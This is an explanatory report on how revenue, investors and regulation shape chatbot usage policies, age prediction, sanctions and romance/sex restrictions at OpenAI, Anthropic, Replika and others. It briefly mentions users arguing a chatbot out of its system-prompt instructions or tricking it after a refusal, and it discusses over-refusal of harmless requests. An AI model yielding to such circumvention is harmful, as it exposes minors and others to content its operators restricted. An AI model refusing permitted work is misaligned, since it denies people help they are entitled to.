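# How commercial incentives shape usage policies and behaviour restrictions in deployed chatbots

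## What limits a chatbot's behaviour, and how are the limits enforced?

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The chatbots in wide use today run on large language models, software that learns from enormous collections of text how to continue any text it receives. Such a model can produce nearly anything people write, including tax explanations, love letters and instructions for making a weapon, so a company that runs a chatbot has to decide what the chatbot may say, to whom, and what happens to users who break the rules. A behaviour restriction is any limit on what the chatbot will say or do. The company may train the restriction into the model, write it into the model's instructions or impose it with a filter.

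General assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, serve many tasks, while companion chatbots offer a lasting character and a continuing relationship with the user. Both are expensive to run, and their companies depend on subscribers, advertisers and investors, who do not all want the same limits. Demand, revenue and harm are most directly linked in romance and companionship. For example, an adult subscriber may leave if a chatbot refuses to flirt, but a parent, regulator or advertiser may object if it flirts with a fourteen-year-old.

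### The documents that set the limits

A usage policy is the contract text that sets out what a company's users, and the outside developers who build products on its models, may not do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, forbids harassment, weapons development, real-money gambling, academic dishonesty and political campaigning, among other uses. Users who break the rules may lose access to the service, and can appeal if they think OpenAI has made a mistake.

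A behaviour specification describes how the model should respond, and the company uses it to steer training. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Curry (2025), in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, reported that the company updated it for users under 18 in December 2025. A behaviour specification only partly overlaps with a usage policy, which governs what users may do. For example, Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, noted that many companies train their models to be polite but do not forbid users to get impolite answers out of them.

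Employees and contractors who write and grade training examples need internal content standards because a principle like "take extra care with teenagers" is too general to show exactly which replies are acceptable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card (the report that a developer publishes with a model), describes how the company turns the Model Spec's principles on teenagers into age-specific provisions of its safety policies. These set stricter thresholds than for adults on sexual content, eating disorders, age-restricted goods and emotional reliance, which is OpenAI's name for unhealthy dependence on or attachment to a chatbot. OpenAI also scores its models' test replies by whether they break its own policies, so relaxing a standard would also make the test easier. Outsiders seldom see such standards. AIChief's *OpenAI sets new safeguards for ChatGPT users under 18*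 reports that a Reuters investigation revealed Meta's, and that the company then adjusted its chatbot rules.

Large customers can get terms that other users can't. Klyman noted that corporate users may be able to negotiate more permissive licences, while individuals cannot. OpenAI now states that it grants specific partners case-by-case exceptions to its bans.

### What companies prohibited in 2024, and what has come out since

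Klyman's study covers these contracts, commonly called acceptable use policies, as they stood in April 2024. He began with an existing list of companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which chatbots run. He searched each company's terms of service for content restrictions. If he found none, he checked the licence of the company's main model, and if either text referred to a separate binding document, he used that. The search produced 30 policies. Nineteen of the developers were based in the United States, and twenty had a text model as their main product; the rest made image, video, audio or mixed models. Klyman read every policy line by line and listed each distinct prohibited use, 127 in total, then went through all the policies again to mark which uses each one explicitly named.

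Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 of the 30 policies. Privacy violations, discrimination and child abuse material each appeared in 21. Far fewer policies mentioned political content (nine), medical advice (eight) or weapons (seven). Anthropic listed 69 prohibited uses, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates only six. Adept, DeepSeek and Together had broad bans on some types of sexual content, while Meta and Mistral ruled out only prostitution and sexual violence. Four developers, including Character.AI, mentioned content that promotes eating disorders.

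More of the 30 policies named misinformation than child abuse material, and Klyman took this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. The counts are weak support for that, because all 30 policies also banned illegal content in general. That ban covers child abuse material whether or not a policy names it, whereas most misinformation is legal and has to be banned by name. The rules against rivals are better evidence of a commercial motive. Twenty-two of the 30 developers forbade customers either to train other models on their model's output or to build a competing service. OpenAI now defends its own version on safety grounds, arguing that a model trained on its outputs can pick up capabilities without the safeguards. But the ban applies only to models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's, and there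 is no obvious safety reason to limit it to those. Klyman also says that in January 2024 OpenAI deleted a line against "military and warfare" uses, reportedly to make partnerships with militaries easier.

Klyman found little data on how developers enforce their policies. Another research project had collected transparency reports from 14 developers. Ten disclosed some high-level details of enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a reason for enforcement actions. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman worried that a company can publish a strict policy, spend nothing on enforcing it and still look responsible.

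On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown of the figure, and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that it gave no baseline. Without knowing how many accounts OpenAI flagged, reviewed and closed in the same months, outsiders cannot tell whether over 200 referrals reflects strict or lenient enforcement. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which may or may not include the missing figures.

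The changelog in OpenAI's usage policy, which goes back to 2021, records a change in how the company enforces its limits. Outside developers once had to submit their applications to OpenAI and wait for approval. OpenAI dropped the approval requirement in October 2022 and the registration requirement in November 2022, and replaced them with a mix of automated and manual monitoring. ChatGPT came out three weeks later. The November 2026 policy again requires advance approval, but only for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses, and for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. For nearly everyone else, OpenAI enforces its limits while people are using the product, mostly with software.

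### A romantic request, layer by layer

Suppose someone with a free ChatGPT account asks the chatbot to play a boyfriend who has missed them all day. According to the birth date on the account, the user is 19. The account is two months old, is used most in the late afternoon, and is full of questions about tenth-grade chemistry.

OpenAI's usage policy does little to limit romantic role-play. It has no rule against such role-play between an adult and the chatbot. For minors, the prohibited uses include "underaged sexual or violent roleplay", but the policy doesn't mention romantic role-play. The August system card does, listing it among the things OpenAI trains the model to avoid with teenagers. A sixteen-year-old who asks the chatbot to be their boyfriend therefore breaks no explicit rule, so OpenAI has to enforce the limit by technical means and can change it without changing the usage policy.

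Training limits the model's behaviour before anyone types the request. A company can start by filtering the text the model learns from; Klyman quotes OpenAI's statement that it reduced "inappropriate erotic content" in the data for GPT-4. The company then fine-tunes the model on examples of good replies. Most companies add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate competing answers and the model shifts towards the kind they prefer. For the boyfriend request, OpenAI needs behaviour that depends on the user's age, so it trains on additional safety data meant to stop the model from entering romantic role-play with teenagers or presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships.

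A company can tighten a chatbot's restrictions through training by adding refusals to the training examples, and loosen them by removing refusals or telling its raters to reward warmer replies. Both changes are slow, because they require a new version of the model, and imprecise. A model that has learned to refuse too readily will also turn down harmless requests, such as help with a love scene for a school play. Developers test for this problem. Anthropic, for example, measured how often Claude 3 wrongly treated a harmless prompt as a violation of Anthropic's usage policy.

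The system prompt, a block of instructions that a chatbot's operator places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, is much quicker to change. An operator can add a sentence telling the model that the user may be a minor and that it should decline romantic role-play, then delete it the same afternoon. When an outside developer builds a companion app on another company's model, the developer writes the system prompt and may well instruct the model to act as a devoted girlfriend. The model company then has to rely on its usage policy, the model's training and any filters it runs for outside developers. System prompts are a weak control because the model's response also depends on everything else in the conversation, so a persistent user can argue against the instructions. OpenAI tests its models against inputs designed to override their instructions.

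A classifier is a separate model that scores a message or a reply for some category, such as sexual content. It runs outside the conversation, so the user cannot argue with it. The company decides what score is too high and whether to block the text, route the conversation to a more cautious model, or flag it for a human reviewer. The boyfriend request and a tender reply would probably both score low for sexual content. The filters that OpenAI describes in the August card would not obviously catch either. One keeps graphic erotic content from reaching users of any age, and further protections restrict sexual content and gore for accounts that OpenAI believes belong to minors. Unless the company has also built a category for romance, a non-sexual boyfriend roleplay passes the filters, and training and the system prompt determine the outcome.

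Filters can also make up for weak training. OpenAI tests its models with these outer safeguards switched off. In the August card, it lists disallowed sexual content as one of two categories where the new GPT-5.6 Sol was not comparable to the model it replaced, and shortly afterwards introduces the erotic-content filter. Any company in a hurry to release a model could accept a looser one and rely on a filter. This works only while the filter stays on, and only in the products where the company runs it.

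A stricter threshold makes a classifier catch more forbidden text but also block more innocent text. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake. In November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier for child sexual abuse material. The company estimates that it flags 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the new tool raises 52 flags where the old one raised 100, and both find the same number of abusive images, each flag is 1/0.52, or about 1.9, times as likely to be right, which is consistent with the company's figure of "about twice". Without a better classifier, a company can only choose which kind of mistake it prefers, and for the boyfriend request the most important mistake is getting the user's age wrong.

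### Age prediction and its errors

In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI set out its plan to tell adults from minors and said it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when the three conflict. The system went live in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, it may use the general topics a person talks about, how and when they use ChatGPT, including the times of day, and how long the account has existed. The estimate can override the birth date the user gave. If the estimate is under 18, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, a version launched on August 18, 2026. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes this version as having no romantic language or implied feelings.

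The account stays active, and its owner receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. An adult can do so through Persona, an identity-checking company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If the check succeeds, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting that user's age. Persona gives OpenAI either a date of birth or an age estimate, so a wrong prediction may be corrected using another estimate, based on the user's face.

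The system can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the age feature had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time of the January rollout, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. If, hypothetically, 120 million of them were minors, a 12% error rate would give adult settings to about 14.4 million minors.

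The obvious response is to bring the rate down, and what this costs depends on how well the system separates the two groups. Suppose it gives each account a score for how young the owner seems. Suppose also that the scores of adults and of minors each follow a bell curve of the same width, with the centres three standard deviations apart, which would be a fairly good separation. Every account above some cut-off gets teen settings. If the cut-off lies *t* standard deviations above the adult average, the share of adults wrongly placed in teen mode is 1 − Φ(*t*), and the share of minors who slip through is Φ(*t* − 3), where Φ(*x*) stands for the part of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A lower cut-off lets fewer minors through and sweeps in more adults:

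| Share of minors taken for adults | Minors with adult settings | Share of adults taken for minors | Adults with teen settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 14.4 million | 3.4% | 23 million |
| 10% | 12 million | 4.3% | 29 million |
| 5% | 6 million | 8.8% | 60 million |
| 1% | 1.2 million | 25% | 170 million |

Only the 12% comes from a report about the real system. The other figures follow from the assumptions and would change a good deal if the separation between the curves were different, though the direction would stay the same. Moving from 10% to 5% protects 6 million more minors and puts about 30 million more adults into teen mode, or five adults for each minor. Moving from 5% to 1% puts about 23 more adults into teen mode for each additional minor protected, because the cut-off is now moving through a range that contains many adults.

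For the same reason, the 12% error rate for minors is less informative than it seems. Keegan gives no matching rate for adults, and a company could halve its error on minors by lowering the cut-off, without improving the classifier. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were getting stuck in teen mode after the rollout. The 12% also predates ChatGPT for Teens, and OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to age prediction* that it keeps refining the model with what it learns from deployment. To show progress, OpenAI would have to publish both error rates, measured at the same cut-off.

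Money partly influences where OpenAI sets the cut-off for treating an account as under 18. An adult wrongly placed in teen mode loses romantic and sexual role-play and has to show their face or an ID to get it back, and some will leave instead. OpenAI also shows no advertisements to accounts it identifies as under 18, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, so it loses some advertising income whenever it misclassifies an adult on the Free or Go plan, the two that carry ads. Giving a minor adult settings costs the company nothing immediately, but may cost it a great deal in court later. AIChief reported that OpenAI's stated rule is to apply the stricter settings in unclear cases, but the company still decides which cases are unclear.

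The account with the chemistry questions could fall on either side of the cut-off. Above it, the stricter rules apply even though the age on file is 19, and a model that behaves as OpenAI intends will decline to play the user's boyfriend. Below it, the chatbot handles the same request under adult rules. Outside tests give some reason to trust the stricter rules to block explicit sexual content. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, found that ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual role-play held up, although other advertised protections failed.

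### Warnings, suspensions and bans

In November 2026, OpenAI added new account sanctions for users who try to find child sexual abuse material in ChatGPT. The chatbot interrupts with a warning that explains the consequences and directs the person to help. OpenAI then removes the flagged conversation and pauses the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available. According to Newsroom America's summary of the announcement, someone who tries again may face longer restrictions and eventually a closed account or a report to the authorities.

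OpenAI is taking a similar approach to violence. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that it was extending its parental notifications to cases where it has deactivated a linked teen account over violent threats or acts. Graduated penalties like these can also be a legal requirement. Klyman notes that Chinese rules from 2023 already required providers to respond to illegal use with warnings, limits on functions and suspensions.

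A company can tighten enforcement by lengthening the pause, allowing fewer repeat offences or letting software close accounts without human review. It can loosen enforcement by doing the reverse or by putting less effort into finding violations. The argument for starting with a penalty as mild as a 24-hour pause is that flags are often wrong or minor. When the video company invideo AI tried out OpenAI's new image classifier, one flagged case in four led to a ban. Banning on every flag would have produced four times as many bans, and each ban also loses a customer. But a pause that nobody follows up has little consequence for the offender, and OpenAI has not yet published figures on how many people try again after one.

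None of these sanctions applies to the boyfriend request as it stands, because the November warnings concern child abuse material and the pauses concern violence. But if the account owner is a minor and the scene turns sexual, it falls under the usage policy's ban on underage sexual role-play. The policy also forbids "circumventing our safeguards", so a teenager who tricks the model into playing along after a refusal has, on a plain reading, broken the contract. A count of police referrals does not measure how often OpenAI penalises anyone for this instead of simply retraining the model.

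## How do chatbot companies earn money, and which limits does each income favour?

A company usually loses some customers when it enforces a limit, and some chatbot companies are already losing money. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. SpaceX owns the Grok chatbot, and its AI segment, which includes the social network X, lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. These companies depend on different customers, and a limit that one kind of customer wants can drive another away.

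### Subscriptions and advertising

A subscriber pays the same amount every month, so the company mainly wants them to renew. It has reason to drop any limit that paying customers notice and dislike, such as a refusal to flirt or a filter that interrupts a story. It can keep limits that most subscribers never run into, such as a ban on writing malware. The company has reasons both for and against limiting how long people chat. For the same fee, someone who chats all night costs more to serve than someone who chats for ten minutes, but is probably also less likely to cancel.

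Romantic apps depend on a small group of paying users. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining companion chatbot* that 214 romantic and adult companion apps took in $162.8 million in the first half of 2026, and that fewer than 5% of companion app users subscribe. Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, has more than 20 million monthly users and charges $9.99 a month for its paid tier. If 5% of those users paid, the upper end for the category, the company would have a million subscribers and earn about $120 million a year from them. A rule change that drove those subscribers away could wipe out most of that income, even if no other users noticed it.

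Companion apps are under pressure to carry advertising because users who don't pay still cost money to serve. Advertisers pay for attention, so an app that shows ads gains from free users and long conversations, but it loses money if brands refuse to appear beside its content. Deepsee.io, a firm that checks advertising quality, flags companion apps as a high risk for brands, according to Rijo. An app that depends on ads therefore has good reason to restrict explicit sex but much less reason to restrict emotional attachment, which keeps people talking without alarming advertisers. Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's business. In August 2026 the company said its ads were on track to bring in $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), or about 2% of its annualised revenue.

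### Sales to businesses and developers

OpenAI's president said in November 2026 that the company now gets most of its revenue from enterprise sales (Landymore). Anthropic has depended on businesses for longer. An analyst at the research firm Emarketer told MediaPost that Claude is "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform" (*Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*).

A bank that puts a chatbot on its website has no use for romantic role-play and would be embarrassed if the chatbot flirted with a customer. It also doesn't want the chatbot to refuse an ordinary question about fraud because the question mentions a crime. A company that sells mainly to businesses like this can therefore restrict sex and romance without losing much revenue, but it loses business if its model turns down legitimate work in areas like computer security or medicine. A company with Anthropic's customers gives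 up very little by refusing to let its chatbot play a boyfriend, so it is hard to judge motives from the rules alone.

Outside developers, a different kind of business customer, generally pay for the amount of text the model processes. So when a companion app runs on another company's model, that company earns more with every extra hour of conversation.

Some customers are large enough to bargain over the rules. Anthropic's five biggest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). (An S-1 is the document a company files in the United States before first selling shares to the public.) Its revenue over that period was about $33.3 billion, so the five paid about $1.7 billion each on average. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue also passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft,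 which compete with it for users.

In the same filing, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in those nine months, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It told investors that tighter enforcement could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate differs from the income from harmful use because it leaves out customers Anthropic never caught and includes everything the caught customers paid, even for permitted work. It also covers breaches of commercial terms, as EconoTimes noted in *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), and these may have nothing to do with what the chatbot said.

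Still, the estimate shows why a company might be slow to look for violations, because a customer it catches in September has been paying since January. Anthropic does enforce its rules on a large scale. Its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of the year. But this count doesn't show how much income the company gave up, because one corporate customer may be worth more than a million free accounts.

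### Government contracts

In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to permit all lawful uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, also designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. But in September a split appeals panel let the designation stand, and Anthropic now wants the full appeals court to reconsider. In its S-1, the company warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and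 that other customers may delay or forgo purchases.

OpenAI accepted the kind of term that Anthropic had refused. Its statement, quoted in the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*, says that the department "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The law therefore sets many of the limits that a usage policy sets for other customers, though how much the protocols add depends on who writes them. A change in the law can widen the permitted uses of the model without any change to OpenAI's rules.

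Government income therefore favours companies that let the customer decide which uses are acceptable. The deal also had a downside for OpenAI, reportedly leading a senior executive to leave in protest. The two companies also differ less than the dispute suggests. Anthropic's usage policy lets it tailor its restrictions in government contracts, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, so it was already willing to negotiate some limits with governments.

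### User data

A company can benefit from a conversation after it ends by using it to train models, improve the product or, in some cases, target marketing. This gives the company a reason to let people confide freely. For example, it collects more data if its chatbot lets users discuss their sexual history than if the chatbot changes the subject. The company also has a reason to avoid limits on its own conduct, such as short deadlines for deleting chats.

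*The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the privacy policies and terms of service of six romantic platforms, three Western (Grok's companion Ani, Nomi and Replika) and three Chinese (Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye). Two of the researchers independently labelled passages in every document by theme, such as data retention or ways to opt out of training, and the team settled unclear cases by discussion. They found that none of the platforms treated intimacy as a separate category of sensitive data, so a user's confession to an AI girlfriend fell under much the same rules as routine account data.

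The study identifies three ways in which the documents turn intimate disclosures into reusable assets:

- **Training by default.** The platforms may train on conversations unless the user objects, and only Grok, Maoxiang and Zhumengdao offer a way to object. Grok has a switch in its settings, while Zhumengdao's users have to contact the company.
- **Broad licences.** Western users keep the copyright in what they write but grant the company sweeping rights over it. Replika's licence is perpetual and irrevocable. Grok's terms allow sharing for "any purpose", which conflicts with its own privacy policy.
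- **Transfer with the business.** Nomi's terms permit it to use users' content in the financing, sale or transfer of the service, so chat histories could pass to whoever buys it.

Users agree to all this when they sign up, before they form any attachment. Zhan and colleagues point out that people tend to disclose more as the attachment grows, and that opting out later does not remove what a model has already learned from them.

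The documents establish what the companies may do with the chats, but not whether any company has sold them or how much the data earns. Companies of many kinds use broad licences, and the study did not compare romantic platforms with general assistants, so it can't show that romance makes the terms worse. Even Nomi's sale clause has an innocent use, since a buyer would need the old conversations for the companions to remember their users. The lack of an opt-out from training at Nomi, Replika and Xingye is harder to excuse, because Grok and Maoxiang offer a simple one.

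One limit in the same documents clearly gives up income. Once Maoxiang identifies a user as a minor, it puts the account in a mode that blocks all purchases, and a minor with a verified name can't leave this mode before turning 18. Grok, by contrast, accepts users from the age of 13 while warning that its output may include "sexual situations". All three Chinese platforms verify users' real names, so regulation probably explains this difference better than the companies' sources of income do.

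### Investors' money

OpenAI can lose $10.9 billion in a quarter only as long as investors cover the gap, so their priorities matter. If they pay for growth in users, a company gains from easy sign-up, lenient age checks and a chatbot that seldom refuses, even when the new users never pay. If they want revenue, free users matter less and the company has more to lose from limits that annoy paying customers. OpenAI seems to be moving towards revenue. It reportedly wants its staff to focus on short-term revenue instead of expanding its user base (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026).

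A company with large cash reserves can more easily turn customers away. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). But he also estimates that it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, and it can meet those commitments only if its revenue keeps growing.

### When does it pay to loosen a limit?

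A simple model combines these pressures. Let *R* be the extra revenue per year that a company expects from loosening a limit. Let *L* be what it would lose if the looser rule led to a disaster, including lawsuits, lost partners and compensation for harm, and let *p* be the probability of that disaster in a given year. Loosening the limit pays when *R* is greater than *p* × *L*, which means *p* is below *R*/*L*.

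Suppose, using invented figures, that allowing sexual role-play for adults would keep 200,000 subscribers who would otherwise cancel, each paying $120 a year. The company would gain $24 million a year. If a disaster would cost $1 billion, loosening the restriction pays only if the yearly probability of one is below 24/1,000, or 2.4%. If half of each subscription goes on computing power to serve the customer, the gain is $12 million and the threshold falls to 1.2%.

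SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended IPO filing, says Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode are meant to give users more flexibility and control, but warns that such modes could lead to lawsuits, a backlash from users or advertisers, and limits on selling its products in some countries or through some partners. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that the company had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, only part of it for complaints that Grok created sexualised images. At $120 a year each, it would take about 4.4 million subscribers to bring in $530 million in one year.

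Nobody knows *p*, and a company learns about it slowly. Suppose it is 4% a year, well above the 2.4% threshold, so loosening the rule is a mistake. The chance of three years without a disaster is still 0.96³, or about 88%. Managers who loosened the rule would probably see three years of extra revenue and conclude they had been right.

The threshold also depends on how much the company has to lose. If a business worth $100 million owes $1 billion and goes bankrupt, its owners lose $100 million and the victims go without most of their compensation. The owners' threshold is then 24/100, or 24%, ten times the threshold for a company that could pay in full. Many romantic apps probably couldn't pay in full either, since the 214 apps in Rijo's figures took in an average of about $760,000 each over six months. The threat of a large lawsuit should therefore restrain OpenAI or Google more than a small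 developer, even if the small developer's chatbot is more dangerous.

The model also includes harm only when the company pays for it. If a lonely user becomes dependent on a chatbot, sees less of their friends and never sues, the harm adds nothing to *L*, and if the dependence keeps them subscribing, it increases *R*.

The model can also include reputation, though its financial effect is hard to estimate. A scandal over a chatbot girlfriend might drive away corporate customers who never used that feature, so a company with large business sales would have more reason for caution than its romance revenue alone suggests. The model can include staff views too. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors it could face low morale and departures if employees come to feel it isn't living up to its values.

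Sincere concern for users doesn't fit a commercial explanation as easily, because someone who thinks a rule would hurt people may reject it even when it is profitable. Anthropic has some legal room to act this way. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose most of its directors. This structure permits the company to give up profit but doesn't show that it will. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms is better evidence, because it lost business as a result. Outsiders still can't tell how far its leaders acted on principle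 and how far they feared losing staff.

### Other explanations for looser rules

A company may loosen its rules out of respect for adults' freedom to choose, as well as for revenue. When OpenAI postponed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, a spokesperson said the company still believed in "the principle of treating adults like adults", as Tom's Guide reported. A company that believes this should treat free users the same way as subscribers, and should respect choices that cost it money, such as keeping one's chats out of training. Replika and Nomi both state that their services are for adults, yet Zhan and colleagues found that neither let users refuse training. That fits revenue-seeking better than respect for autonomy, though a missing contract term is weak evidence about why a company allows romance.

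A company may also loosen a rule because its chatbot refuses too many harmless requests. In that case, it would measure its mistaken refusals, correct them, and show that the model still refused harmful requests. It would also fix refusals that nobody pays extra to avoid, such as refusing to write the love scene for a school play. If the company loosened only the romantic features it sells to subscribers, needless refusals would be a poor explanation for the change.

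Competition is harder to separate from revenue-seeking, because it affects policy through revenue. If a rival begins to allow romance, the number of subscribers who would leave over a refusal might rise from the invented 200,000 to 500,000. The gain from loosening would then be $60 million, and the threshold would rise from 2.4% to 6%, even though the danger to users had not changed. Business customers can leave too. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models was "existential" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

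A company under competitive pressure should loosen its rules soon after a rival does, so the timing of rule changes gives some evidence of that pressure. Its lobbying may be better evidence. A company that would prefer strict limits but can't afford to adopt them alone should welcome a law that binds everyone, whereas one that just wants the revenue should oppose it. But a large company might also support a strict law to burden smaller rivals.

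Internal records would be the best evidence of why a company changed a rule, especially the figures managers looked at when they approved it. A forecast of how many subscribers would stay suggests the motive was revenue, while a table of wrongly refused requests suggests it was a quality problem. Outsiders rarely see such records unless a lawsuit forces their release. Without them, the most informative cases are those in which principle and income conflict, such as when a company keeps a permissive rule for adults after losing advertisers over it.

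## Why have companies changed their rules on romance and sex for adults?

Replika, a companion app run by Luka, removed erotic role-play in 2023 and restored it for some users within two months. OpenAI announced erotica for adults in October 2025 and shelved the plan the following March. xAI, the part of SpaceX that develops Grok, sold flirtatious characters to subscribers. Changes like these are better evidence of motive than rules that have never changed, because the company had to choose when to act and usually gave a reason.

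### What each company allows adults

The companies' rules differ much more on sex than on romance. They revise these rules often, so the older entries below may be out of date in December 2026.

| Company | Romance with an adult | Sexual conversation with an adult | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No ban in the usage policy | ChatGPT restricts erotic content; the adult mode has no launch date | September–November 2026 |
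| Anthropic | Developers may give Claude a relationship persona | Usage policy bans explicit content, including erotic chats | September 2025–January 2026 |
| Google | Not mentioned in the prohibited-use policy | Banned if made for pornography or sexual gratification | December 2024 |
| Meta | Allowed | Explicit content banned, with a reported exception for romantic role-play | April 2025 |
| xAI | Allowed, and sold as a feature | Allowed in fiction; pornographic depictions of real people banned | 2025 |
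| Character.AI | Allowed | Pornographic content banned | 2025 |
| Replika | Subscribers can choose a romantic partner | Erotic role-play restored for older accounts | March 2023 |

A commercial explanation partly fits the table. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, bans erotic chats, while xAI and Replika have charged individuals for intimacy. Character.AI fits less well because it bans pornographic content even though it also depends on individual users, many of whom want sexual role-play. A company may also have set its rule years ago for reasons that no longer apply.

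### Replika's reversal in 2023

In early 2023, Replika advertised racy pictures and role-play. It had about 250,000 paying subscribers, and a yearly subscription cost $69.99. If all of them paid that price, subscriptions brought in about $17.5 million a year.

On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. New users had to give only a name, an email address and a gender, so the app had no way of keeping children out. The authority also objected that the chatbot gave replies unsuitable for minors and could harm emotionally fragile people. It warned that Luka could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. That same month, users in many countries found that their companions had begun to reject sexual advances.

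Many of these users described the change as the loss of a partner, and moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said that the company had never intended Replika as an erotic product and had added filters for safety. In late March she let users who had joined before February 1, but not those who joined later, switch back to the earlier version. She said that these people had lost a relationship because of the update and that the company could make up for it only by giving them their partners back.

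The regulator's order and Kuyda's explanations are documented, but the claim that the order caused the removal is an inference from timing. The scope of the change complicates that inference. The order covered only Italy, and it concerned children and unlawful data processing, not erotica between consenting adults. Luka could have responded by blocking Italian users or checking ages. Removing the feature worldwide makes more sense if the company expected other regulators to follow, or if it was already planning the change. Kuyda's statement that Replika was never meant for erotica is hard to reconcile with the advertisements.

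Luka restored erotic role-play only for existing users. If it had wanted only revenue, it should have offered the feature to new customers as well, since they pay the same price. But it also had little reason to return the feature to the people most attached to their companions if it thought the feature was too dangerous to offer. Restoring it only for existing users fits Kuyda's explanation, but it also fits a company trying to stop cancellations and refund requests without drawing in new users whose ages it could not check, so we can't tell from the rule which is right.

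In 2025 the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million, which was below the maximum but roughly a third of that estimated yearly subscription income. It found that, as of February 2023, the company had lacked a legal basis for its data processing, an adequate privacy policy and age checks.

### What users do when the limits change

A company deciding whether to restrict romance needs to know how many customers would leave. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026) provides the best public evidence on how they react. It examines Reddit posts by people describing their own romantic or sexual relationships with chatbots. The researchers began with 1.38 million posts from 60 forums, used software to search for first-person phrases such as "my AI partner" close to words about companions or relationships, and kept only the strongest matches. A clustering program sorted these by topic, and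 three reviewers read a sample from each cluster and named it. The team dropped one incoherent cluster, leaving 3,292 posts from July 2017 to August 2025.

About a quarter of the posts, 847, were about what the study calls platform governance, meaning application rules, moderation and policy decisions. The largest group, 1,022 posts, was about technical problems. Some of these also involved restrictions, because users often noticed a new limit as a change in their companion's personality after an update. Only 200 posts were mainly happy accounts of a relationship.

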